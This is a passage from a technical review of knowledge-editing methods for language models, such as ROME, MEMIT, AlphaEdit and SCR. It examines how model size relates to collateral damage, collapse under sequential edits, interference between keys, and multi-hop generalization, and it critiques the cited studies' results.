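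| Editor (% correct) | GPT-2 Medium (355M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 52 | 63 |
| ROME | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| MEMIT | not tested | 32 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 21 | 38 | 54 |

Even the unedited models do much worse than on the ordinary test, where GPT-J scored 83%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to repeat recent text, in this case "English". ROME lowers scores far more than this tendency alone. It scored 76% on GPT-2 XL in the ordinary test and 14% here, so the edited model usually gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

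Every editor scores higher on GPT-J than on GPT-2, but unedited GPT-J also scores higher than unedited GPT-2, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the evidence for an effect of size preliminary. After a ROME edit, the share of the unedited model's score that remains is clearly larger in GPT-J, at about half, than in either GPT-2 model, at about a quarter. With MEMIT the share is nearly the same in GPT-2 XL (62%) and GPT-J (63%), so its apparent gain comes from the better baseline.

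A second measure gave similar results. The neighbourhood score compares only two words, so it can't detect a model that now favours "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after each edit. In units of 10⁻⁵, the divergence for ROME on the harder test was 2.5 in GPT-2 Medium, 3.3 in GPT-2 XL and 1.8 in GPT-J. For MEMIT, it was 0.90 in GPT-2 XL and 0.99 in GPT-J. (The values are probably so small because the program averaged over some 50,000 possible tokens instead of summing.) ROME again disturbed GPT-J least, but the divergence showed no steady trend with size, and MEMIT disturbed GPT-J slightly more than the smaller GPT-2 XL.

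### Other facts about the same subject

Editors that locate a fact by its subject are especially prone to altering the subject's other facts. ROME's key represents the Eiffel Tower as a whole, so the model retrieves the new value whether the prompt is about the tower's city, height or builder. The only safeguard is the term that keeps the model's description of the subject stable while ROME searches for the value.

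It is not always clear whether such a change counts as damage. Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, the model wrote that Curie often worked with his wife, Marie Curie, on radiation. Afterward, it named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator and credited Curie with the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues count this as good generalization, since someone in medicine would plausibly have had medical colleagues. But the edit did not mention his colleagues or achievements, and someone who wanted to change only his field would probably not want the model to credit him with a vaccine.

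Ren and colleagues measured this kind of damage. One of their datasets comes from Cohen and colleagues' work on ripple effects, and many of its specificity questions ask about other facts concerning the edited subject. The models answered in free text, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each answer matched the correct one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, got 23.6% of the specificity questions right before editing, 6.2% after single ROME edits and 15.2% after single AlphaEdit edits.

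Leaving the weights alone does not fully prevent the problem. Ren and colleagues also tested SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. With the whole dataset stored, specificity fell from 29.7% to 11.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 31.9% to 22.2% for Mistral-7B, but only from 30.2% to 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The retrieved text must have misled the two older models. The three models are nearly the same size, so the difference reflects how well a model uses its prompt more than how many parameters it has.

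### Gradual decline, then sudden failure

A model's general abilities barely change after a single edit but decline as edits accumulate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Llama-2-7B scored 45.9% before editing and 45.8% after one ROME edit.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracks this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random sequences of 1,000 CounterFact edits. As the edits accumulate, it measures whether new edits succeed, whether earlier ones survive, and how well the model does on four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

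With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeds at first, but the neighbourhood score drifts down, a few earlier edits are lost, and the model slowly gets worse at the language tasks. Then a single edit, which the paper calls a disabling edit, causes new edits to start failing, wipes out almost all earlier ones, and makes performance on the language tasks collapse. On average, a disabling edit left the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did.

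MEMIT went through the same two stages. Fine-tuning with limited changes caused only the gradual decline, but it overwrote earlier edits so quickly that only a handful survived at any time. MEND lost earlier edits almost at once.

With ROME, both stages occurred in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J. The sudden failure could come after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on which facts were in the sequence. Because the sequences varied so much, testing four of them could reveal only a very large effect of model size.

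### General abilities from 160 million to 12 billion parameters

Li and colleagues made the widest comparison of sizes, using six Pythia models. These models suit the purpose because they share a design and training data. The team made 10, 50 and 100 CounterFact edits in sequence with ROME and with MEMIT, then ran four benchmarks: MMLU, BBH (hard reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning).

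They conclude that ROME's damage grows more slowly in larger models, and that size makes no difference with MEMIT. Here are the main results, in percent:

| Pythia model | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, 10 ROME edits | BBH, unedited | BBH, 10 ROME edits | MMLU, 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 410M | 26.1 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 26.3 |
| 1B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
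| 2.8B | 28.0 | 22.7 | 28.7 | <0.1 | 25.6 |
| 6.9B | 25.7 | 1.9 | 27.6 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 12B | 26.2 | 2.6 | 28.7 | 0 | 25.9 |

The ROME results do not support the conclusion. After 10 edits, the two middle models (1B and 2.8B) kept most of their MMLU score, more than the two smallest models did, but the two largest lost almost all of theirs. The middle models also did best on CommonsenseQA, scoring near 20% while the other four scored zero. By 50 edits, MMLU was close to zero at every size.

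Disabling edits could explain this pattern. If one edit can ruin a model, the model's state after 10 edits depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues appear to have used only one sequence of edits per model. Repeating the test with many sequences would show whether the 1B and 2.8B models are really sturdier.

The benchmarks were also too hard for these models. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five. The unedited Pythia models score about the same, and none exceeds 5% on GSM8K. A fall to zero therefore means that the edited model no longer produces usable answers. It isn't evidence of lost knowledge, because the unedited models showed little knowledge of the subjects tested. Li and colleagues call such models muted because they return empty strings or random characters.

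With MEMIT, none of the six models stopped producing answers within 100 edits. The only visible loss, from 28.0% to 25.6% in the 2.8B model, is probably a mistake, because all twelve MEMIT scores listed for that model are identical to those for the 6.9B model and fit the larger model's baseline much better. MEMIT therefore shows no effect of model size here, but with scores at chance level, only a complete breakdown would have been visible.

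Gradual damage is easier to see in models that score well above chance. With ROME, Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell to 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. Mistral-7B's score fell from 62.3% to 61.5%, 38.6% and zero after the same numbers of edits.

Some benchmark scores can rise even when edits ruin a model. On ToxiGen, where a model must label statements as toxic or harmless, Mistral-7B went from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, although its MMLU score had fallen to zero. Other ruined models in the study scored exactly 56.7% or 43.3%. These scores add up to 100%, so each of these models probably gave every statement the same label.

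### How many edits each model survives

Ren and colleagues tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through more than 1,000 zsRE edits. AlphaEdit declined slowly, with edit success falling from 83% to 69%. MEMIT held at 71% after 500 edits and was at zero by 1,000. Putting these results beside the earlier ones gives a rough idea of when each model fails:

| Model | ROME fails after | MEMIT fails after |
|---|---|---|
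| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100 to 1,000 edits | more than 1,000 |
| Pythia (160M to 12B) | fewer than 50 | more than 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50 to 100 | 100 to 500 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 to 100 | 100 to 500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20 to 50 | 500 to 1,000 |

The studies used different tests and different versions of the editing programs, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Even so, how well a model withstood editing had little to do with its size. GPT-2 XL, among the smallest models in the table, still answered questions after 1,000 MEMIT edits, while Llama-2-7B had stopped answering by 500. With PMET, a variant of MEMIT, the order was reversed. GPT-2 XL stopped answering within 50 edits, but Llama-2-7B's MMLU score was almost unchanged after 1,000.

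All these edits were made one at a time. In the MEMIT experiments, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both kept working after 10,000 facts were inserted in a single batch. Fluency, measured by how varied the generated word sequences are, fell by 0.4% in GPT-J and by 2.3% in the larger GPT-NeoX.

### Specificity and reasoning can come apart

An edited model can keep its general abilities and still lose many facts, so a mathematics test alone can miss the damage. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on five sets of competition-level mathematics problems, and its average score was 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. But sequential AlphaEdit edits to the same model cut its specificity on zsRE from 15.5% to 8.0%, so the model lost about half of what it had got right.

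ROME damaged both. The mathematics average fell from 50.7% after 10 edits to zero after 100. The early damage was uneven across other tests. After the same 10 edits, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 18.7% on graduate-level science questions, but only from 87.8% to 85.2% on easier ones.

### Results at 13 and 14 billion parameters

Ren and colleagues also edited Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. The table gives specificity on zsRE after a single edit and after all the dataset's edits were made in sequence, again with freely written answers. The single-edit figures for the 8B model cover only the first 100 facts.

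| Editor (% correct) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| ROME, single edits | 7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| ROME, whole dataset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 13 | 7.1 | not tested |
| AlphaEdit, whole dataset | 8.4 | 2.4 | not tested |
| SCR, whole dataset | 16.0 | 17.5 | 11.5 |

After a single ROME edit, all three models lost roughly half of their correct answers. Under the lenient rule, GPT-J's neighbourhood score had fallen by less than 5% with ROME. The questions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the stricter scoring.

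AlphaEdit did worse on the 13B model than on the 8B one, probably because the two models come from different families. Ren and colleagues could not get AlphaEdit to work on Llama-2-7B at all, so it seems poorly suited to the Llama-2 design at any size.

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B belong to the same family, but only the smaller model had chat training. After ROME or MEMIT had applied every edit in the dataset, neither model answered any specificity questions correctly. After PMET, the 7B model also answered none correctly, while the 13B model answered 6.3% correctly, half its baseline. PMET made few of the intended changes to the 13B model, so less damage is to be expected. Only 4.8% of its edits succeeded, and the unedited model already gave 3.0% of the new answers.

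SCR raised specificity above the baseline in Llama-2-13B and left it almost unchanged in Qwen3-14B, but it slowed answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that SCR beats every parameter editor in every condition they tried, which is true of its average over their four measures but not of each measure. In single edits to Qwen3-14B, for example, ROME's edit success was 68.5% and SCR's was 49.3%. After long sequences of edits, SCR was clearly better, because ROME had destroyed both models' ability to answer.

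## Why edits disturb other facts, and whether larger models suffer less

ROME's update formula also shows how much an edit shifts the model's other facts. The shift depends on how much each fact's key overlaps with the key of the edited fact, so editing should do less damage in larger models if their keys overlap less. Researchers have measured these overlaps in models of several sizes, but have hardly tested whether smaller overlaps mean less damage.

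### How far one edit moves another fact

ROME adds Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ to the matrix *W*, where *k*ₑ is the key of the edited fact. Let *k*ⱼ be the key of some other fact, and let δ = *v* − *Wk*ₑ be the gap between the edited fact's new value and its old one. Multiplying the update by *k*ⱼ and filling in Λ gives

$$(W' - W)k_j = p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_e)^{T}k_j}{(C^{-1}k_e)^{T}k_e}$$

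Hu and colleagues call this the interference term. The number *p* is the share of the edit that also applies to the other fact. At *p* = 0 the other fact does not change, and at *p* = 1 it changes as much as the edited one.

In the hand-worked ROME example, *C* was the identity, *k*ₑ was (1, 0) and δ was (−1, 2). A neighbour with key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its value shifts by (−0.6, 1.2). A fact with an overlap of 0.1 shifts by only (−0.1, 0.2), which may well be too small to change the model's answer.

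How much an edit disturbs another fact depends on how much their keys overlap after a rescaling called whitening, rather than on the overlap between the raw keys. The whitening comes from multiplying by *C*⁻¹, which discounts directions that are common in ordinary text. In the second ROME example, the raw keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) are only 45 degrees apart, but *p* is zero, so the edit did not change the output for (1, 1). For (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key, *p* is −1 and the output shifts by (1, −2). In Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the whitened keys of different facts were mostly close to 90 degrees apart, while the raw keys showed no such pattern.

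Some of this interference does not depend on model size. Facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, so *p* between them is close to 1 in any model, even one that separates different subjects well, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre.

A larger gap δ also does more damage, because moving a value further moves everything that overlaps with it further. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, then used ROME to change which entity came next. Accuracy on facts from a different ring fell by about 2 points when the new answer was one step along the ring from the right one, and by 67 points when it was two steps away.

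The edits also distorted the distances between the model's internal vectors for the entities. In a separate set of edits that corrected the model's own mistakes, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues saw a milder version in Llama 3 8B after 36 edits to questions about the order of the months. The further the false month was from the true one, the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. They did not compare model sizes.

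After many edits, the total shift in fact *j* is the sum of the separate shifts:

$$\sum_i p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

Hu and colleagues argue that this sum grows in proportion to the number of edits, which is true if the shifts point the same way. But they also found that the overlaps average about zero, so positive and negative shifts should partly cancel. If the shifts were independent, 100 edits would typically move a fact 10 times as far as one edit, rather than 100 times as far.

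### Overlap in small and large models

Hu and colleagues measured *p* for every pair among 128 CounterFact facts that all their models could complete correctly. They tested eleven models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-13B, and found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, the values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models.

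Hu and colleagues measure bunching by kurtosis, which is high when most values are tiny and a few are extreme. Kurtosis describes the shape of the spread, not the size of the overlaps, so it can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 overlaps are 0.1 and the other 50 are −0.1. Their kurtosis is 1 and their mean square is 0.01. If instead 98 are zero, one is 1 and one is −1, the kurtosis rises to 50, which Hu and colleagues would read as less superposition, even though the mean square doubles to 0.02.

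They also list the 20 highest overlaps in the first layer of four models, which is more direct evidence. Each pair counts twice, once for editing each fact:

| Model | Overlaps of at least 0.5 | 20th-highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 20 or more | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 20 or more | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 16 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 14 | 0.07 |

Large overlaps become rarer as GPT-2 grows, at least in this layer, but the highest ones remain. For the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, the overlap in GPT-2 Small is 0.98 in one direction and 0.87 in the other. The two values differ because *p* divides by the length of the edited key. In GPT-J the overlap is 1.00 in both directions, so an edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same to Bukovsky's.

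Hu and colleagues think such pairs overlap because the subjects are related, but similar spelling may be a simpler explanation. Each key comes from the last token of the subject, and many of the pairs that score 1.00 in GPT-J end in the same letters or digits, such as Patrick Rambaud and Pierre Trabaud, or Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives the last token without the rest of the name. Two subjects that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer.

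In GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention, so the rest of the name makes some difference. GPT-J's sharp split, with 14 overlaps at 1.00 and none of the others above 0.13, is therefore probably due more to its design than to its size. ROME normally edits later layers, where both models could already have combined the whole name.

Model size also predicts overlap poorly across families. By the kurtosis measure, the two Llama-2 models show more overlap than much smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models. Overlap is lower in early layers than in late ones, which could be one reason Yoon and colleagues got their best results from editing the second layer of Llama-3-8B.

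If overlap determines the damage, edits should disturb fewer neighbouring facts in larger models. But in the CounterFact results, single ROME edits reduced specificity slightly more in GPT-J than in the smaller GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. Overlap could still determine the damage, because neighbourhood prompts use similar subjects, whose overlaps may be among those that don't shrink. The gap δ may also be larger in larger models, and Hu and colleagues did not compare it across sizes. Their editing experiment used only GPT-J, which gradually lost confidence in unrelated facts as ROME edits accumulated.

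### A budget that grows with the square root of width

Wider models should have less overlap, because two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that loss fell almost in inverse proportion to width in toy models that store many more features than they have dimensions. This is compatible with the estimate, since the square of a random overlap is inversely proportional to width.

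Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, turns this into an estimate of how many edits a model can take before it noticeably forgets other facts:

$$K^{*} = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

Here τ is the acceptable total disturbance, η is the average size of an edit, and *c*/√*d* is the typical overlap. The ratio α is the number of stored features per dimension. If α is above 1, an edit cannot cancel its side effects on all the other features, and it leaves a share 1 − 1/α of them unprotected.

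For Llama-2-7B, Guo uses a width of 4,096, τ = 0.1, *c* = 1.10, η = 0.87 and α = 2.1:

$$K^{*} = \frac{0.1 \times 64}{1.10 \times 0.87 \times 0.524} \approx 12.8$$

Doubling the width multiplies the budget by √2, from about 13 edits to about 18.

Some of these inputs are questionable. An α of 2.1 implies only about 8,600 stored features, and a 7B model surely stores more facts than that. With a much larger α, the budget would fall to about 7. Guo also chose τ to match the point where forgetting becomes measurable, and τ values from 0.05 to 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19. The match with the measured number for Llama-2-7B is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

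The last step of the proof has a more serious problem. It assumes that the edits are independent, in which case their side effects partly cancel and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits. But the formula for *K*\* follows only if the side effects add up in full. With Guo's own constants, the two assumptions give very different budgets:

| How side effects combine | Budget at width 4,096 | Budget at width 8,192 |
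|---|---|---|
| They add up in full | 13 | 18 |
| They partly cancel, as independent shifts would | 85 | 171 |

The measurements fit the square-root law better than the proof does. Guo made ROME edits to six models and recorded how many each could take:

| Model | Width | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 4.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 6.2 | 6 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 9.1 | 9 ± 2 |
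| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 11.4 | 12 ± 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 12.8 | 13 ± 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 13.6 | 14 ± 2 |

The three largest models all have the same width, so measuring how the budget grows with width requires the smaller models too. From GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, the width rises 5.3-fold and the measured budget 2.6-fold. That is close to the 2.3-fold rise that the square-root law predicts, and well below the 5.3-fold rise expected if the budget were proportional to width. The side effects of ROME edits apparently accumulate more than independent shifts would, though nobody has tested the law above a width of 4,096.

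It is also unclear which width matters. The length of ROME's keys equals the MLP's inner width, which is 11,008 in Llama-2-7B and 16,384 in Pythia-6.9B. If inner width determined how many edits a model tolerates, Pythia-6.9B should tolerate about 20% more than Llama-2-7B, but it tolerated slightly fewer. This is weak evidence because the margins were only one or two edits.

Guo's detailed results for Llama-2-7B do not entirely match the thesis's text. The model retained 90.8% of a set of trivia facts after 10 ROME edits and 84.1% after 15, so retention fell below 90% at about 11 edits, rather than the 15 or so given in the text. The theory also predicts that spreading edits over three layers, as MEMIT did here, should triple the number of edits the model can tolerate to 38, but retention with MEMIT fell below 90% at about 16.

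### Why the budget is not a ceiling

Guo advises retraining once a model has used up its budget, and argues that no editing method can avoid the limit. Yet researchers have made thousands of edits to Llama-3-8B, which is also 4,096 wide, without destroying it. The results differ partly because Guo counts the budget as used up when the model has lost about a tenth of its other facts, long before it stops working.

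The rest comes from how the editing method handles earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives upper bounds on how large the edited weights can become. ROME and MEMIT compute each update without accounting for earlier edits, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit adds a penalty that protects earlier edits, so the bound grows with the logarithm of that number. If a method solves for all edits jointly, the bound does not grow with their number. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 would multiply the growth by 100 for ROME and MEMIT and by 2 for AlphaEdit.

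These are worst cases, but experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same ranking. Sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit less badly, while a joint solution still worked at 10,000. An editor can reproduce the joint solution one edit at a time by keeping a running sum of *kk*ᵀ over all the keys so far and measuring each gap against the original weights. The keys still overlap just as much, but the solution accounts for the overlaps.

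Overlap between facts also cannot easily explain every collapse. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five pairings of model and editor over 1,000 sequential edits. Three fell to about chance on MMLU, including MEMIT on a Mistral model, which scored 24%. MEMIT on a Qwen model still scored 60.5%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and specificity on neighbouring facts looked normal. If interference between similar subjects had caused these collapses, specificity should have fallen first.

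### Small changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the model's hidden vectors rather than overlap between individual facts. These vectors vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, which the paper calls dimensional collapse. An edit that shifts the vectors equally in all directions can swamp the normal signal in the directions that hardly vary, but has little effect elsewhere.

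To put a number on this, they record the hidden vectors for *n* inputs and find the principal directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each. The typical size of the signal in direction *k* is σₖ/√*n*, where σₖ is the singular value for that direction. If an edit shifts the vector by *c*ₖ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

As an invented example, if an edit shifts the signal by 0.1, the change is 1% in a direction where the signal's typical size is 10, but ten times the signal where the typical size is 0.01. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any in their training. If successive edits shift the signal in the same direction, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

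Ren and colleagues present this as a falsifiable hypothesis. Their argument has a gap because they don't claim that the weak directions carry important information, and even a huge relative change in a direction does no harm if later layers don't use it.

Their measurements show no clear effect of model size. They computed the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the vectors effectively span, for two 8B models and Llama-2-13B. Outside the last few layers, it was between 75% and 83% of the width in all three models, a fairly mild collapse. In the final layer, it fell to 25% and 34% in the 8B models and 28% in the 13B model. Layers of T5-3B, which has a different architecture, ranged from 3% to 44%. Given these measurements, the theory gives no reason to expect a 13B model to be more or less fragile than an 8B one.

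As edits accumulated, larger relative changes were correlated with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT. For ROME, the rank correlation was between −0.86 and −0.91 on all four measures, including specificity. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation on any of them. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence that the relative changes cause the damage, since both increase with the number of edits.

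The most direct test looks unreliable. Ren and colleagues report that a single edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit caused a relative change above 1 in nearly all of the 4,096 directions, in every layer listed from 5 to 30. That is hard to reconcile with how little harm one AlphaEdit edit does. The three editors also change the weights differently, so they should not have identical effects in one layer and very different effects in the next. Yet the average shift in layer 30 was 9.00 for all three, while in layer 31 it was 0.53 for ROME, 0.03 for MEMIT and 0.05 for AlphaEdit.

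A mismatch between the texts used before and after the edit would explain this. The average relative change for AlphaEdit in layer 15, leaving out the single largest value, is about 1.1, which is roughly how much the vectors of two unrelated texts would differ. If the texts were mismatched, these figures do not measure the effect of an edit.

Another reason to doubt the largest values is that the weakest signals may be partly rounding error. In all three Llama-type models, the strongest direction is millions of times as strong as the weakest, and often tens of millions, which is near the limit of what 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

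### Whether weak directions are fragile or safe

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the damage to changes in the strong directions instead. They decomposed the MLP weight matrices of Llama-3-8B into singular directions, sorted them into ten groups from strongest to weakest, and added random changes of equal total size to each group in turn. Changes to the strongest two groups sharply reduced scores on language tasks, while changes to the weakest three had little effect. The comparison is a little unfair because the strong groups contain fewer directions, so each one changes more.

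Their editing results are more convincing. As 2,000 MEMIT edits accumulated, the strongest directions rotated almost 90 degrees from where they began, and the model collapsed. Zhang and colleagues then built REVIVE, a filter that removes the part of each update that touches the strongest directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT still had 83.5% edit success on zsRE after 10,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, and further tests went up to 20,000 edits.

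Confining edits to weak directions reduced the damage to edited models, but it should have increased the damage if changes in those directions were the cause. AlphaEdit gives similar evidence, since it confines updates to directions that ordinary keys rarely use and withstands more edits than MEMIT. Neither result quite refutes Ren and colleagues, whose weak directions are those of the hidden vectors, not the weights or keys. But together they make changes in the strong directions the more likely cause of collapse.

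The two accounts seem to imply opposite things about larger models. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) found that when MLPs in Llama-style models are made wider, most of the extra width goes into weak directions. In a model with 130 million parameters, doubling the MLP's width raised a measure that counts weak directions by a factor of about 2.1, and a measure dominated by strong directions by a factor of about 1.5. If weak directions are fragile, a wider model has more places where a small edit can do damage, but if they are safe, it has more room for edits.

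The second possibility seems more likely because REVIVE and AlphaEdit work so well, but no one has properly tested how either method performs across model sizes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, which come from three families. A better test would be to make the same long sequence of edits to several sizes of one family, with and without the filter, and record *p* and δ throughout. That would also show whether the smaller overlaps in larger models protect their other facts.

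## Whether the consequences of an edit follow: multi-hop questions

An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change the model's answers about which country the tower is in and which river runs nearby. Most editing methods change only that one fact, so the other answers depend on whether the model combines it with the other facts it stores. Larger models might do this better because they are better at reasoning, or because they store more facts to combine.

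### Six tests on one edit

RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built, runs up to six tests on each edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition, edited fact first | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | now includes Carminowe's profession |
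| Composition, edited fact second | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | the same as before |

The two composition tests are multi-hop questions that differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain of reasoning. To answer the question about Paisley Park Records, the model must identify Prince as the label's founder before it can use the edit.

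Cohen and colleagues made single edits with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, let the models write up to 20 tokens, and checked whether the text contained the right object. Averaged over the tests, accuracy was between 38% and 66%. These averages overstate performance on the other tests because subject aliasing, which never scored below 86.8%, raises them. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME correctly answered about 38% of the questions in each composition test and 26.5% of the logical ones. With MEND, it did better on logic (39.1%) but much worse on composition (17.0% and 13.6%).

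ROME's average score rose unevenly with model size across six models, from GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). On edits to randomly chosen facts, it was 48.8% on GPT-J (6 billion), 48.7% on LLaMA-7B and 58.3% on GPT-NeoX. The models larger than GPT-2 XL come from different families, so differences in design or training data could partly explain the rise among them.

Cohen and colleagues also tested in-context editing, which puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The size of the model mattered less than which model was used. On random facts, in-context editing averaged 81.0% on GPT-NeoX, 82.5% on the much smaller LLaMA-7B and 90.3% on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 did worse than LLaMA-7B on the logical questions, apparently because it often declined to answer.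 In a sample of 100 such questions for each model, GPT-3 gave replies like "unknown" to 49% and LLaMA-7B to 28%.

### What the filter leaves out

These scores cover only part of the benchmark. Cohen and colleagues dropped every edit that failed, and every question that depended on facts the model could not produce before the edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, they ask about the person's new siblings only if the model can name the new mother's children. The share of questions that survived was, in percent:

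| Edited facts | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) | LLaMA-7B | GPT-NeoX (20B) | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 29 | 33 | 44 | 45 | 55 |
| Random | 33 | 34 | 49 | 46 | 74 |
| About popular subjects | 71 | 76 | 87 | 86 | 94 |

The filter is useful because, without it, a wrong answer about Carminowe's profession might only mean that the model had no information about Carminowe. But it also means that each model was tested on a different set of questions. The questions that the filter kept for GPT-NeoX but removed for GPT-J are presumably about more obscure facts, which are likely to be harder to combine with other facts, so the filter probably makes the gain from size look smaller than it is.

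If every question the filter removed counted as a failure, GPT-J's score on random facts would be about 17% (34% of 48.8%) and GPT-NeoX's about 27% (46% of 58.3%). The larger model's relative lead would grow from about 20% to about 60%.

The unfiltered score matters to someone using an edited model, since the answer is wrong whether the model lacks the second fact or fails to use it. The filtered score is better for studying the editor. ROME's score still rose with model size after filtering, so the rise can't come only from larger models recalling more of the supporting facts. It could still come from larger models recalling those facts more reliably, because a model passes the filter if it can produce a fact at all. Comparing the models only on questions that passed the filter for all of them would be fairer.

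### How much more a larger model knows

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how factual recall grows with model size. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and checked the references automatically against publication databases. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula to a recall score between 0 and 1:

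$$q = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a score of 0.11 at 7 billion parameters and 0.35 at 70 billion. For a topic with a million works, it gives 0.24 and 0.57. The two coefficients imply that doubling the parameters roughly makes up for a topic being ten times rarer.

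Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405B version recalled had a median of 806. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the smaller overlaps in larger models, which let the weak signal of a rare fact stand out from the interference.

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, and its numbers apply to references, which may not behave like facts about people or cities. But larger models very likely know more of those facts too, which directly raises their multi-hop scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small and a large model both recall an edited fact 90% of the time and both chain two facts correctly half the time. If the small model knows 30% of the second facts and the large one 60%, their multi-hop scores will be 13.5% and 27%, even though the edit works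 equally well in both.

### Three sizes of one family

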